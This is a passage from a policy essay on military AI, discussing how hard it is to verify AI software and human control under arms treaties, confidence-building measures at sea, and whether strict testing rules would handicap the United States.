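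The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one. The neutrons coming from the two types differed, so experts developed a detector that measured them and let inspectors identify a missile without taking it apart.

No comparable test exists for AI. Fujimoto and Benz note that researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but that their methods do not yet give results all experts would accept. Software is also much easier to hide or change than a missile. An army could show inspectors a cautious targeting model and install a different one on the same computers the next day.

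Human control may be even harder to verify than the software. Inspectors would have to learn how long officers spent on each target, what information they had and whether they felt free to refuse. No army would willingly show a rival those records during a war, and even if it did, they would prove only that officers had formally approved each target.

A treaty without inspections can set a standard, but it may not restrain a government that wants to cheat. Kritski and Almeida cite the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as an example of fear of a weapon leading to global rules. The convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers has a better record, but few armies depended on those weapons, whereas decision-support software is already central to how American forces fight.

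Arms control treaties do not always last, even when inspectors can verify compliance. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it, and New START has since expired.

Fujimoto and Benz therefore also discuss confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of limits on weapons. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to stop their warships from harassing each other at sea. Sailors could see whether the other side was obeying the rules. A similar agreement could require American or Chinese officers to contact the other government before boarding one of its merchant ships. That would have given Chinese officials a chance to challenge the false report about the cargo, without anyone having to inspect the chatbot. However, a warning could also help a real smuggler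 get rid of the evidence.

### Do strict rules help rivals?

Opponents of strict rules argue that they would put a careful army at a disadvantage. The June memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and accuses America's competitors of using AI with little regard for human oversight. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports a similar argument from senior defence leaders, who think the United States may have to build autonomous weapons if its competitors do. War on the Rocks, which favours stronger safeguards, concedes that they could hold a military back against an enemy that has none.

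This argument is convincing where seconds matter, as in missile defence, but Directive 3000.09 already exempts many defensive weapons from senior review. The argument is much weaker for planned strikes and intelligence reports. American forces could have attacked the Minab site a day later or followed the Chinese ship for a few more hours, and there is no public evidence that either delay would have done them much harm.

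Careless use of AI can also weaken the military that uses it. Gallego's letter warns that an accident could lead a host country to close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy might try to cause such an accident by deceiving a system the Pentagon fielded too quickly. So even a commander who cares only about winning has reason to want the system tested.

Steckler goes further and argues that testing can speed up adoption, because soldiers use equipment they trust. He cites a RAND estimate that testing takes up 21 per cent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 per cent for guided weapons, but skipping it can cost more. The makers of THAAD, a missile defence system, began testing it in 1995 and went through years of failures, which they blamed on rushed development and poor quality control. The Army did not get it until 2008. Steckler also blames limited testing for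 the Switchblade drone's poor performance against Russian jamming in Ukraine.

The evidence for this argument comes mostly from weapons, whose failures soldiers can see. Crews soon lose confidence in a drone that crashes, which gives the manufacturer a reason to test the next version properly. But Maven, which is decision-support software, spread quickly despite an apparent lack of rigorous testing. Distrust among users is therefore unlikely to force the Pentagon to test such software, so Congress or senior officials would have to insist on testing.
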